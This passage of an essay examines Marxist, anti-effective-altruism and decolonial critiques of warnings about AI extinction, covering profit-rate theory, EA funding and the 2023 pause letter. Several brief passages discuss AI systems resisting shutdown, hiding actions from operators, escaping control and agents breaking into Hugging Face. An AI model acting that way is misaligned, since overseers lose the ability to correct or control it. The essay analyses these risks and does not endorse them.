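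Some Marxists think this last condition will prevent mass automation. Marx noticed that the English did not use an American stone-breaking machine because they paid the "wretch" who broke stones so little that the machine would have cost more. Pompougnac (2026), in *AI and the Class Struggle*, makes the same argument about AI. He points out that textile companies moved to places with cheap labor, such as Bangladesh, instead of getting rid of human labor. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, covers several Marxists who agree that the profit motive makes mass unemployment from AI unlikely, though they expect more precarious work. Pompougnac overstates the point when he writes that humans "always end up costing less than machines". By Marx's figure, the power loom put 800,000 weavers out of work in England, and some of them were by then living on twopence-halfpenny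 a day. If AI keeps getting cheaper, as Song assumes, low wages will protect fewer and fewer jobs.

### Okishio's objection

Marx's arithmetic does not explain why an employer would install machines that reduce profits. The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio took up this problem in *Technical changes and the rate of profit* (1961). *Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit* (Nakatani and Hagiwara 1997) summarizes his objection as being that Marx ignored the test of profitability a new technique must pass before anyone adopts it. Okishio assumed that employers adopt a technique only if it cuts their costs at current prices. He proved that if real wages stay the same, the general rate of profit cannot be lower after competition has spread the new technique than it was before.

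The rate of profit can rise even when constant capital grows relative to wages. In an invented economy that produces only corn, it at first takes 40 bushels of seed and 40 bushels of wages to grow 100 bushels. The cost is 80, the profit 20 and the rate of profit 25 percent. A new method needs 60 bushels of seed to grow the same 100 bushels, but so few workers that wages fall to 15. The cost falls to 75, the profit rises to 25 and the rate of profit rises to 33 percent. Constant capital, which here is the seed, was equal to the wage bill under the old method and is four times as large under the new one.

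This contradicts the table because the table holds s/v, the ratio of surplus value to wages, at 100 percent. In the corn economy workers still receive the same corn for each hour, but corn now takes less labor to grow, so they produce the equivalent of their wages in a smaller part of the day and spend more of it working for the employer. The ratio rises from 50 percent to about 167 percent. Marx knew of this effect and thought it too weak to prevent the fall. In a later chapter of the same volume he writes that even a rising rate of surplus value tends to appear as a falling rate of profit.

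The table also keeps constant capital near 100, which is doubtful in an economy where machines make machines. Marx noted that machine-made machinery contains less labor and so has less value. In the limiting case of the corn economy, 70 bushels of seed yield 100 without any workers. The corn then has no value by Marx's definition, because no labor went into it, but the owner still ends the year with 30 more bushels, a gain of 43 percent. Song's model reaches a profit rate of zero only if some constant capital keeps a positive value. So even if full automation eliminated value in Marx's sense, the owners of the machines could keep getting richer in goods, land and weapons.

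Other Marxists reply that Okishio compared two economies at rest instead of following one through time. Freeman (2012), in *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem*, objects that the proof solves for all prices at once. In practice, a company buys its machines at last year's prices and sells at this year's, which the new technique has lowered, so its return on the money it laid out can fall. Andrew Kliman, in *The Okishio Theorem*, accepts the mathematics but denies that the usual economic conclusion follows from it. Samuel Bowles, who published his own proof in 1981, wrote that the result "clearly does not disprove" a falling rate of profit, because it holds only while the goods that wages buy stay the same. Li, Gu and Liang tested the theorem on American nonfinancial corporations from 1947 to 2018. Once they controlled for real wages, a rising ratio of constant to variable capital was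 associated with a higher rate of profit in the long run. This is evidence for Okishio's theorem, but companies still depended on large workforces throughout that period, and a nearly workerless economy could work quite differently.

### From value to agency

The dispute over profits is about whether capitalism could survive full automation. It has no bearing on whether a machine could kill people, but some socialist writing moves easily from the first question to the second. The full argument would be that only living labor creates value, and that a machine is objectified labor, so whatever it does is really the work of the people who made it. On this view, a machine is not an agent, and it makes no sense to fear that it will turn on humanity.

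Hardly anyone states every step of this argument, but its conclusion is common. The Communist Party USA's *The dual nature of AI* says the future is not about machines "taking over" but about who takes over AI. Demarty finds talk of superintelligence "a little silly", declines to discuss it in any depth, and ends by advising socialists to think less about what AI will do and more "about who is really doing it".

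The argument fails because "value" in Marx measures social labor time, and a thing that creates none can still cause harm. Marx thought horses the worst of the great sources of power in early industry, "partly because a horse has a head of his own". In his accounting a draft horse, like a loom, passes on what it cost and adds no new value, but it can also bolt and kill the driver. He admired James Watt's steam engine as a source of power "entirely under man's control". The horse and the engine are alike in adding no new value but differ completely in how well people can control them. Even a machine under full control can kill, and Marx wrote that crowded factory machinery produced its list of killed and wounded as regularly as the seasons.

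The extinction argument requires an AI that can act against its owner's wishes, as a horse can and a steam engine cannot, and that is far more capable than a horse. The labor theory of value gives no reason to expect such a system or to rule it out. The relevant evidence comes from experiments and incidents involving AI agents.

Tanuro (2026), in *Theses for an ecosocialist critique of artificial intelligence*, calls intelligence a product of the evolution of life. Anyone who accepts this as a definition can refuse to call a computer program intelligent, but a program that can break into a hospital's network is just as much of a problem for the hospital whether or not it is called intelligent.

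The second step is also weak. Pasquinelli may be right that a model's abilities come from the work of millions of people, but a system's origin does not determine what it will do. Children learn nearly everything they know from other people and still do things nobody taught them.

### Capital as the real agent

In a stronger version of the argument, machines seem to have power over people, but that power is really capital's. Marx develops this idea from two descriptions of the automatic factory by Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system. In the first, workers skillfully tend a system of machines; in the second, the factory is a "vast automaton" and the workers are merely some of its organs. Marx thought the first description could apply to any large-scale use of machinery, but the second applied only to its use by capital, under which the machine confronts the worker as "dead labour,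 that dominates, and pumps dry, living labour-power".

In a factory, the machine sets the pace of work, but it runs at that pace because the owner profits from it. Owners also brought in machines to defeat their workers. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, told a commission that after the long strikes by engineers in 1851 he had introduced self-acting tools and cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750. A man who lost his job there might well have felt that the machine was against him, though the decision was Nasmyth's. On the Marxist view, people who fear an AI with a will of its own are making the same understandable mistake, attributing to the AI what the company that owns it has decided.

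Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue, like Bender and Hanna, that "AI" covers too many different things to name a single object. They say that people who speak of it as one autonomous agent, including protesters, lose sight of the individuals and companies that make the decisions. Demarty makes the point more bluntly, writing that technology does not throw people out of work any more than a sword kills them.

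The view of AI as machinery owned by capital has considerable merit. It puts responsibility on people who can answer for their decisions, and it explains why a company might release a system before it knows how to control it. If a firm tells an AI system to cut costs and patients die as a result, the firm and the pressure it was under are to blame.

But the extinction argument concerns a system that acts against its owner too. The machines in Marx's factory served their owners. Ure praised the self-acting mule, a spinning machine, because it taught "the refractory hand of labour" to be docile, and a mill owner could stop it by shutting off the steam. An AI that hid its actions from the company running it, or kept the company from switching it off, would not be carrying out capital's purposes in any ordinary sense. Capital might still be responsible for the disaster, just as a laboratory that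 cut corners would be responsible for an escaped germ, but establishing blame would not stop the germ from multiplying. The comparison with a sword also fits badly with Demarty's own explanation of how engineers make these systems, because a sword does only what its holder makes it do.

Public ownership would give an AI laboratory less reason to hurry, which is a real advantage. But if the laboratory trained its models by the same methods, they could acquire unintended objectives in the same way, so they would still need safety checks. This is a problem for the theory that all the agency a machine appears to have belongs to capital, because that theory implies that a superintelligence in public hands should be safe.

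### If AGI counted as labor

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff question whether the Marxist premise that only human beings create value would still hold once AGI existed. The machines Marx knew each did a particular job, whereas a person can learn almost any job. In *Capital* he defined labor power as the mental and physical capabilities that a human being uses to produce things. A machine that could do any task and plan its own work would have many of the same capabilities, and the three writers are unwilling to exclude it from this definition merely because Marx had only humans in mind.

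On Marx's terms, ability alone would not make an AGI a wage worker. A wage worker owns his labor power and has to sell it to live. An enslaved person also works, but the slaveholder buys the person outright, as he would buy a horse. An AGI owned by a company would likewise remain part of constant capital, however capable it was. An AGI that had to sell its services to pay for its electricity and computing power would be much harder to classify. Researchers outside the Marxist tradition have met the same difficulty. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) asks whether AGI without subjective agency would be labor at all, and whether production without people would invalidate the labor theory of value. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) finds the labor theories incomplete for such an economy and would judge human activity partly by how much it helps people flourish.

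What Marxists should expect of capitalism depends on whether AGI counts as labor. In Song's model, an economy that replaces all its workers also destroys the source of its profits. But if AGI counts as labor, artificial workers could supply the surplus, and capital could go on accumulating without human beings. *Inhuman Power* takes this possibility seriously and argues that AI on its present course is capital's ultimate weapon and could make humanity obsolete, and that only a communist revolution would prevent this. Marx had already written in the *Fragment on Machines* that the worker "appears as superfluous" wherever capital has no need of him.

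This scenario comes closer to the extinction warning than most Marxist writing does, and it does not require machines to rebel. People would lose their place because an economy run for profit no longer needed them. The scenario is speculative, and being unneeded by capital does not by itself mean dying out. To explain extinction, the theory would need a further cause, such as competition between people and machines for energy and land. But it does remove the reassuring assumption that capital must keep workers alive because it depends on their labour.

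### AI as a means of liberation

Other Marxists argue that the left should want this technology. The Socialist Equality Party, a small American Trotskyist party that publishes through the World Socialist Web Site, adopted a resolution on AI at its congress in August 2026. Blake (2026) introduced the resolution in *AI, the crisis of capitalism and the tasks of the SEP*, saying that the movement had never before devoted a whole congress resolution to a single technology.

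*AI and the fight for socialism* (2026), a party resolution published by the World Socialist Web Site, says that AI is the product of humanity's collective labor and has "an immense liberating potential". It blames the harm on the corporate oligarchy that owns AI. American employers announced nearly 400,000 job cuts in the first five months of the year and cited AI as the leading reason. Governments use AI to track immigrants. The Maven targeting system, which incorporated Anthropic's Claude, generated about 1,000 bombing targets on the first day of the war on Iran. The resolution maintains that none of these uses comes from the technology itself. It quotes Leon Trotsky's 1927 essay *Culture and Socialism*, which says that the wage slave "can only be freed through the machine".

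The party therefore regards hostility to AI as "a profound error" and a modern form of Luddism, and likens it to hostility to vaccines. It calls the anger behind this hostility understandable. In May, the World Socialist Web Site had written that nobody had given students who booed AI the political tools to distinguish a technology from the social order that uses it. The party has its own AI tool, Socialism AI, which Blake described as important for educating workers.

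*Capital* partly supports the party's position. Marx wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the way employers used machinery instead of the machinery itself. But he also wrote, in the same chapter, that one could write a history of inventions made since 1830 for the sole purpose of giving capital weapons against workers' revolts. A machine designed to break strikes is not neutral. In *Technology creates monsters* (International Viewpoint, December 2026), Eliana Como also rejects the idea that technology is neutral. She agrees with the party that the economic system is the root of the trouble, but she counts the exploitation of millions of "data workers" as part of what AI is. A new owner could end that exploitation only by producing the technology differently.

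Loss of control is harder still to fit into the party's distinction between a technology and how people use it, because no one is using a system that has escaped its operators. This danger would remain even if the resolution were right about every abuse it lists.

Demarty also wants AI under socialism, but with more conditions. He finds it "utterly inconceivable" that a society could plan its economy well without machine learning, which Amazon already uses for its internal planning. (Evgeny Morozov and Aaron Benanav have debated socialist planning at greater length.) He wants AI to take over drudgery and dangerous work, but not love, art or other things people should do for themselves. Above all, he wants a socialist government to publish the source code and training data of its planning systems, so that ordinary people could make decisions about them with the help of experts.

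Publishing the code would make it much harder for officials to blame the computer for their decisions, but the code alone would not show what a trained network has learned. Demarty's planners would have to find out what goals such a system was pursuing before they trusted it with an economy, and frontier AI companies do not yet know how to do that reliably.

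## Left criticism of effective altruism and its money

Marxist critics of AI ask who owns the machines, while other critics on the left have asked who paid to spread the warning about extinction. Their answer usually begins with effective altruism (EA). *Defective Altruism*, published in Current Affairs in 2022, has the subheading "Socialism is the most effective altruism". Some of the critics' charges concern the movement's philosophy and others its donors, but few address whether AI is dangerous.

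### From malaria nets to extinction

EA first focused on poverty. As graduate students at Oxford, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord promised most of their future earnings to charity, and in 2009 they launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to give at least a tenth of theirs. They compared charities by how much good each extra pound would do. Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of MacAskill's first book in the *London Review of Books*, describes one of his examples. MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at $3,400, so a financier who gives $50,000 a year for 40 years can expect to save around 580 people who would otherwise have died. A doctor in a poor country might save 300, but if she had not taken the job, someone else probably would have, and would have saved most of them.

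This reasoning applies regardless of where the people helped live, and some effective altruists concluded that it also applies regardless of when they live. At the movement's 2015 conference, held at Google's headquarters, existential risk dominated much of the discussion. In *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism*, a 2022 *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill, Lewis-Kraus asked whether followers who now worried about runaway AI had seen the threats clearly or lost their way.

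Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired the movement, has resisted the change. Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) quotes his argument that helping people out of poverty is as likely as almost anything else to improve the long-term future, and would be worth doing even if it didn't.

### What the large numbers depend on

The argument for the change uses expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose that 10^15 people, a million billion, could live in the future if humanity avoids extinction. A grant that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion then saves

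10^15 × 10^−9 = 10^6

or a million lives in expectation. At $3,400 a life, it would take $3.4 billion worth of malaria nets to do as much good. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same grant saves eight lives, and $27,200 worth of nets would match it.

The figure of 10^15 is low for this literature. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique by two existential risk researchers, cites estimates of 10^16 if humanity never leaves Earth and 10^58 if it fills space with simulated minds.

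The result depends heavily on the premise that creating a good life is as valuable as saving one. Many people think instead that how well people live is what matters, and that the number of people is morally neutral. Anyone who holds this view can exclude nearly all of the million. The calculation also assumes that future lives will be worth living, that humanity will survive every other danger long enough to produce them, and that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a smaller, nearly certain one.

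It also assumes that somebody knows whether the grant will raise or lower the risk. If the grant is as likely to raise the risk by one in a billion as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many people might live in the future. This is a practical problem with AI, because funding a cautious laboratory could make the technology safer or push its rivals to go faster.

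Srinivasan gives a more extreme version, using Nick Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future lives. She reports that even if the figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion people. But the multiplication gives 10^30 expected lives, which is 10^21 times a billion, so the reported ratio is ten billion times too small. Correcting the error doesn't change the argument, and a calculation that leads to the same conclusion despite an error this large gives its users very little to check their judgment against.

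The case for worrying about AI does not depend on longtermism. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a defense of the movement against some of its critics, points out that people who fear advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100. Hardly any of those who have rearranged their lives around the risk think it is as small as one in a billion. If a research program lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 of the people now alive in expectation, as many as $27 million spent on bed nets would save. This argument depends on the factual premise that the danger is large enough and well enough understood for a program to reduce it by that much. Singer's doubts about longtermism don't apply to it.

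Cremer and Kemp also separate the goal of preventing extinction from longtermism. They argue that very different moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, including the suffering it would cause the people alive at the time. They object that the field's founding definitions cover much more than extinction. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would belong in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war. Most socialists would reject this classification, but they can still want to prevent nuclear war.

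### Srinivasan on institutions

Srinivasan's main objection is political. She writes that EA "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it". MacAskill's book contains little about debt, imperialism or the exploitation of labor, and the word "oppression" appears in it once. Still, by the time she was halfway through, the book had persuaded her to set up a regular donation to one of the charities it recommends.

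Srinivasan concedes that nothing in principle prevents effective altruists from supporting an anticapitalist revolution if that would do the most good, but she doubts they could ever find out whether it would. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He used the historical odds of such a student reaching Parliament, one in thirty, and valued the attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asks what value he would put on becoming a revolutionary, when the outcome would be an unrecognizably different world. She thinks people facing such problems have to rely on ordinary political judgment, in which effective altruists have no special skill.

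Jeff McMahan's *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016) replies that an individual has to decide what to do based on what others will actually do. "I am neither a community nor a state", he writes. He compares the critics to someone who blames a doctor for treating war victims instead of working to eliminate the causes of war. He takes economists' criticisms more seriously because they offer evidence that foreign aid can help dictators, since a government that leaves health care to charities has more to spend on weapons.

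Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argues that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. If changing institutions would do more good than buying malaria nets, effective altruists should change institutions. He also compares radical reform with preventing extinction, since both have a low chance of success and a very large potential benefit. Critics who rank radical reform above malaria nets therefore need a principled reason not to rank preventing extinction above them as well. Major reforms take so long that many of the people they benefit will not be today's poor, so these critics too are asking people in need now to wait for the sake of people in the future.

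This defends the principle better than the movement's record. *Effective altruism and systemic change* (Broi 2019) suggests that critics should instead examine the movement's working assumptions, such as the idea that each further contribution to a cause does less good than the one before. That is reasonable for malaria nets, since the people in most danger can get them first. It is a bad assumption about a strike, where the first few workers to walk out may lose their jobs and the last few may win it for everyone. An international agreement to limit AI would probably resemble the strike, so a donor who judged each contribution separately could easily miss the value of building support for one.

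### Crary on political struggle

Crary thinks better working assumptions would not be enough. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), published in *Radical Philosophy*, she attacks the idea that people should make moral judgments from "the point of view of the universe", where it makes no difference who is helping whom. She argues that people can recognize an injustice only if they have the right sensitivities and know some of its history, so a detached observer misses facts that people inside a struggle can see. Political movements also try to change what a society regards as fair, and she thinks it is confused to measure that change like the effect of a medical treatment.

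Crary's argument explains why solidarity fits badly into effective altruism's method. In Srinivasan's example, a person should comfort a bereaved friend because the friend is in distress, even if spending the evening earning money for charity would do more good. A worker who refuses to cross a picket line may be acting for a similar reason.

Crary's practical evidence comes from animal charities. In 2019 the EA-affiliated group Animal Charity Evaluators gave its two highest ratings to nine organizations. At least eight focused on farmed animals, and six of those eight worked mainly to improve conditions within industrial farming. Crary says such ratings undervalue groups whose results are hard to count, such as vegan groups in Black and Brown neighborhoods that work through churches and local markets. She calls EA "a textbook case of moral corruption" because it profits from the economic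 system that produces much of the suffering it tries to relieve.

Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo answer that effective altruists can use history and social theory to assess movements. Crary replies that they would still be looking only for causal effects. But organizers care about effects too. Union leaders who called a strike without asking whether it could succeed would fail their members, however strong the members' solidarity. Her ratings example is more persuasive than her general theory, because a rating system can favor whatever is easy to count even if detached moral judgment is possible.

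In her later essay, Crary applies the criticism to AI. She objects that Ord and MacAskill rank AI above climate change, which is already killing people and harms racialized and Indigenous groups most. She suspects that longtermists prioritize AI partly because they think they have the tools to deal with it. Brennan replies that the ranking reflects a factual disagreement about which danger is more likely to cause extinction. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand.

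That answer is fair but incomplete, because Crary also objects to using extinction as the measure of how bad a disaster is. A strong longtermist would consider a disaster that killed four billion people but left the rest able to recover almost negligible compared with extinction, while someone who counts only the people now alive would consider it half as bad. Someone who gives up longtermism therefore still has a good reason to worry about AI, but climate change and nuclear war look much more urgent than they do in Ord's ranking.

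### The charge of eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published the harshest criticism in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL for overlapping beliefs and communities: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of the first four look forward, in various ways, to enhanced humans, superhuman machines and the settlement of space. Rationalism here means a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason.

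*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says the drive to build AGI has its roots in 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics. It says the racism, ableism and class prejudice of eugenics survive in the movement to build AGI, and that companies use the language of "safety" to escape accountability for systems that harm marginalized people.

Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. Crary adds more recent cases. In 2023, Bostrom apologized for a racist email he had written in the 1990s, and she considers the wording of the apology racist too. In a 2013 doctoral thesis, the longtermist Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country does substantially more for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more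 innovative and productive. He has since added a note denying that he thinks the lives of people in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable.

Beckstead's argument deserves the criticism, because it uses people's economic output to rank their claims to be rescued. But rejecting the extinction warning because of its origins would be another genetic fallacy. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two of the founders of modern statistics, were eugenicists, and scientists of all political views still use their methods. The claim that a capable AI system with the wrong objective would resist being switched off does not depend on believing that some people are worth more than others.

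Brennan thinks the acronym also groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres also place in the group, thinks delaying AI will cause deaths. Brennan accepts that the two share assumptions an outsider might miss, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, but knowing this wouldn't help anyone predict the policies either man supports. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on this question than Andreessen is.

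### Who paid

The complaint about donors is the best documented. Cremer and Kemp found that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a funder set up by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk, and another $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. It had also given $55 million to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Elon Musk gave $10 million that helped start the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with existential risk. By November 2025, when it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy had directed more than $4 billion to all its causes.

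Much more money seemed to be on the way. Crary cites an estimate from the summer of 2021 that donors had pledged $46 billion to EA causes. MacAskill put the figure at $30 billion the following May. Both totals included the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. MacAskill had met Bankman-Fried, then a student, in 2012 and encouraged him to earn money to give it away. FTX's charitable Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, committed $14 million to his main organization, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised.

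FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Brennan says effective altruists universally condemned the fraud. Crary, however, cites reporting that some of them had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's conduct as early as 2018. She regards the crime as "a sideshow" because her objection applies equally to legal gifts. She argues that large foundations shape public life without answering to voters, and that their tax exemptions reduce the money voters can decide how to spend.

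Money from Anthropic could soon far exceed these sums. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype cofounder who has long funded research on existential risk, led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX bought a stake for $500 million in 2022, and its bankruptcy managers sold it two years later for about $1.3 billion. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the $965 billion valuation that Seymour cited before the company's shares began trading in November 2026, each 1 percent of Anthropic was worth $9.65 billion, roughly twice what Open Philanthropy had directed under its old name. Nobody can say exactly how much of the company effective altruists own, since some of the people concerned reject the label. But the listing makes it easier for those who hold shares to turn them into donations.

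### What the money proves

Whether AI is dangerous does not depend on who funds research into the danger. Cremer and Kemp, who call the field elitist and want to democratize it, still accept that unrepresentative views may be correct. The money did not create the idea either. Bostrom published his first paper on existential risks in 2002, two years before the founding of Facebook, the source of the fortune that Dustin Moskovitz later used to fund the field.

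Money can still distort the evidence that reaches the public. Donors worried about AI may end up funding researchers who already share their concerns, just as AI companies end up staffed by sincere believers, so agreement among those researchers is weaker evidence than it seems. Money can also bias the evidence towards playing down the risk, because investors have spent far more on building AI than philanthropists have spent on warning about it.

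Donor influence probably matters most in the choice of remedies. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next century and acknowledges that slowing its development could help, but he recommends policies that support research into aligned AGI instead of delaying or stopping the technology. The same field is more willing to restrict dangerous biological research. Cremer and Kemp suggest this may be because advanced AI is central to the future that techno-utopians hope for, while risky experiments on viruses are not. In a later version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say the dominant approach is aligned with the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

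Donors who own shares in Anthropic have a further reason to prefer remedies that leave the company in business. Some have supported stronger measures anyway. In March 2023 Tallinn signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Musk also signed it, and announced his own AI company that July.

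## Criticism from the Global South and decolonial writers

In March 2023, Tallinn and Musk signed an open letter that included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The signers held that such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders" (reproduced in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). Most people on the left could agree with that. But critics from the Global South and scholars of colonialism's legacy asked whom "we" included.

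The Global South is a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, most of them former colonies. The term is more political than geographical, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, but not Australia.

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) describes historical colonialism as the seizure of territory, the exploitation of land and labor, and direct control over how a society worked. It uses "coloniality" for the patterns of power that outlived colonialism, which decolonial work tries to undo. Following the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, the paper looks for these patterns in authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. It also borrows the idea of a metropole, a center of power that sets the terms on which a periphery lives, and suggests that technology companies now occupy this position. Part of this criticism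 came from inside such a company, since Mohamed and Isaac both worked at DeepMind.

### Who speaks for humanity

There is good evidence that a few rich countries have dominated the debate. A 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines, cited by Mohamed and colleagues, found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia underrepresented. The same year, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a G20 declaration on international data flows, because they did not see their priorities in it. Mohamed and colleagues make a similar complaint about the Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 meeting organized by the Future of Life Institute and dealt with autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI. They call both issues critical but object that the drafters overlooked how unevenly the risks would fall, since such dangers reach conflict zones in developing countries first.

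The best-known reply to the pause letter was harsher. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published it on March 31, 2023, through DAIR, Gebru's institute. The letter had cited their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which criticized the biases and environmental costs of large language models. As quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they support some of the letter's proposals but find them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds. They consider it more pressing that companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, that synthetic media reproduce oppression and damage public information, and that power is concentrating in a few hands. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they trace the harms to "the acts of people and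 corporations" and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor. Mitchell had already told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The reply is closer to the letter than its tone suggests. Like the letter, it refuses to let "a few privileged individuals" decide what everyone else must adapt to, and it attributes the race to "the profit motive" instead of treating it as inevitable. A supporter of a pause could endorse both points. The reply's weak point is the word "imagined", because AI agents do not need minds to compete with human hackers. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist when she criticized the letter.

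All four authors had made their careers in the United States, though Gebru grew up in Ethiopia. She later signed a more international letter with the Pakistani digital rights lawyer Nighat Dad and others. In Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, the signers complain that technology executives and "their public relations departments" have defined the media's coverage of AI risk, while the harms fall disproportionately on the signers' own communities.

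In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’* (2020), international relations scholar Audra Mitchell and co-author Chaudhury criticize the whole genre of popular writing on human extinction and global catastrophe. They ask "whose world, exactly, is expected to end", and conclude from the genre's assumptions that its real concern is "securing white futures". They recommend Black, Indigenous and other nonwhite writers for more just visions of the future.

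As a claim about motives, this criticism is hard to test and probably unfair to many of the people it covers. Someone can leave Africa out of a book on extinction through ignorance and still want Africans to live. The criticism is more useful as a claim about assumptions. A writer who measures disasters by whether "civilization" recovers may discount places that aren't needed for that recovery. Nick Beckstead's argument for giving priority to saving lives in rich countries shows that this concern has a basis.

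This affects who is entitled to accept the danger, but not how large it is. Roughly 85 percent of people live in the Global South. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone is roughly right, the companies are mainly risking the lives of people who own none of their shares and cannot vote for the governments that regulate them. A decolonial critic who believed the extinction warning would therefore have more to object to than one who dismissed it.

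### Worlds that have already ended

The argument from past catastrophes comes mostly from writing about climate change. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte objects to stories in which a stable present gives way to a dreadful future, because colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through much of what others now dread, including ecosystem collapse, economic ruin and forced relocation. The United States removed many Potawatomi people from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma in the 19th century, and Whyte thinks his ancestors would have regarded the present as a dystopia. He quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse", and Heather Davis and Zoe Todd, who put the loss of Indigenous life in the Americas at 50 million people.

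Whyte does not discuss AI, and readers could apply his argument to it in opposite ways. Some might conclude that extinction is a worry for people whose world is still intact, and that those living with the results of an earlier catastrophe should deal with them first. That may be a reasonable priority, but the earlier catastrophe doesn't make a later one smaller. Gross's sentence depends on the word "survived". Survivors can recover land, revive a language or take a government to court, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so.

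Whyte's account of time gives a reason to care about extinction. He explains that the Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant, and describes deciding what to do by imagining a conversation with both. People ask what their ancestors would make of the present and what coming generations would thank them for. He adds that this way of thinking does not rule out ordinary planning for the future. Without coming generations, half of this conversation would be lost.

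Others might conclude that the past makes the warning more credible, because more capable powers have already taken control across several continents and left the inhabitants with little say. Whyte describes his people's dystopia as a time of "dramatically curtailed collective agency", which is close to the permanent loss of power that Joseph Carlsmith counts as an existential catastrophe. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, an essay from within the climate justice movement, calls today's danger "the culmination of those generations of recklessness" in which a few powerful men ended any world in their way. On this reading, AI companies that take risks with other people's lives are continuing an old practice. Some people who worry about AI have used the same history. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued from the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro that a fairly small advantage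 can be enough to take over a much larger society.

I think of the precedent as evidence about societies and not about machines.

The conquerors were humans with familiar aims, such as land, gold and labor, and epidemics and Indigenous allies helped them. Their success shows that a society can lose control of its future to a better-equipped power that cares little for it. Whether AI systems could become such a power, with aims of their own, is a technical question that the history of conquest cannot settle.

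According to *Apocalypse from Below*, many political theorists consider apocalyptic politics inherently dangerous, and green thinkers fear that it produces authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis. Other theorists have recently tried to reclaim it. Chipato and Chandler are wary even of hopeful decolonial visions, which they think can reproduce the discipline and assimilation they were meant to replace. The fear of authoritarian responses also applies to AI, since a government could cite the risk of extinction to justify domestic surveillance or withholding advanced chips from poorer countries.

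### Data, minerals and labor

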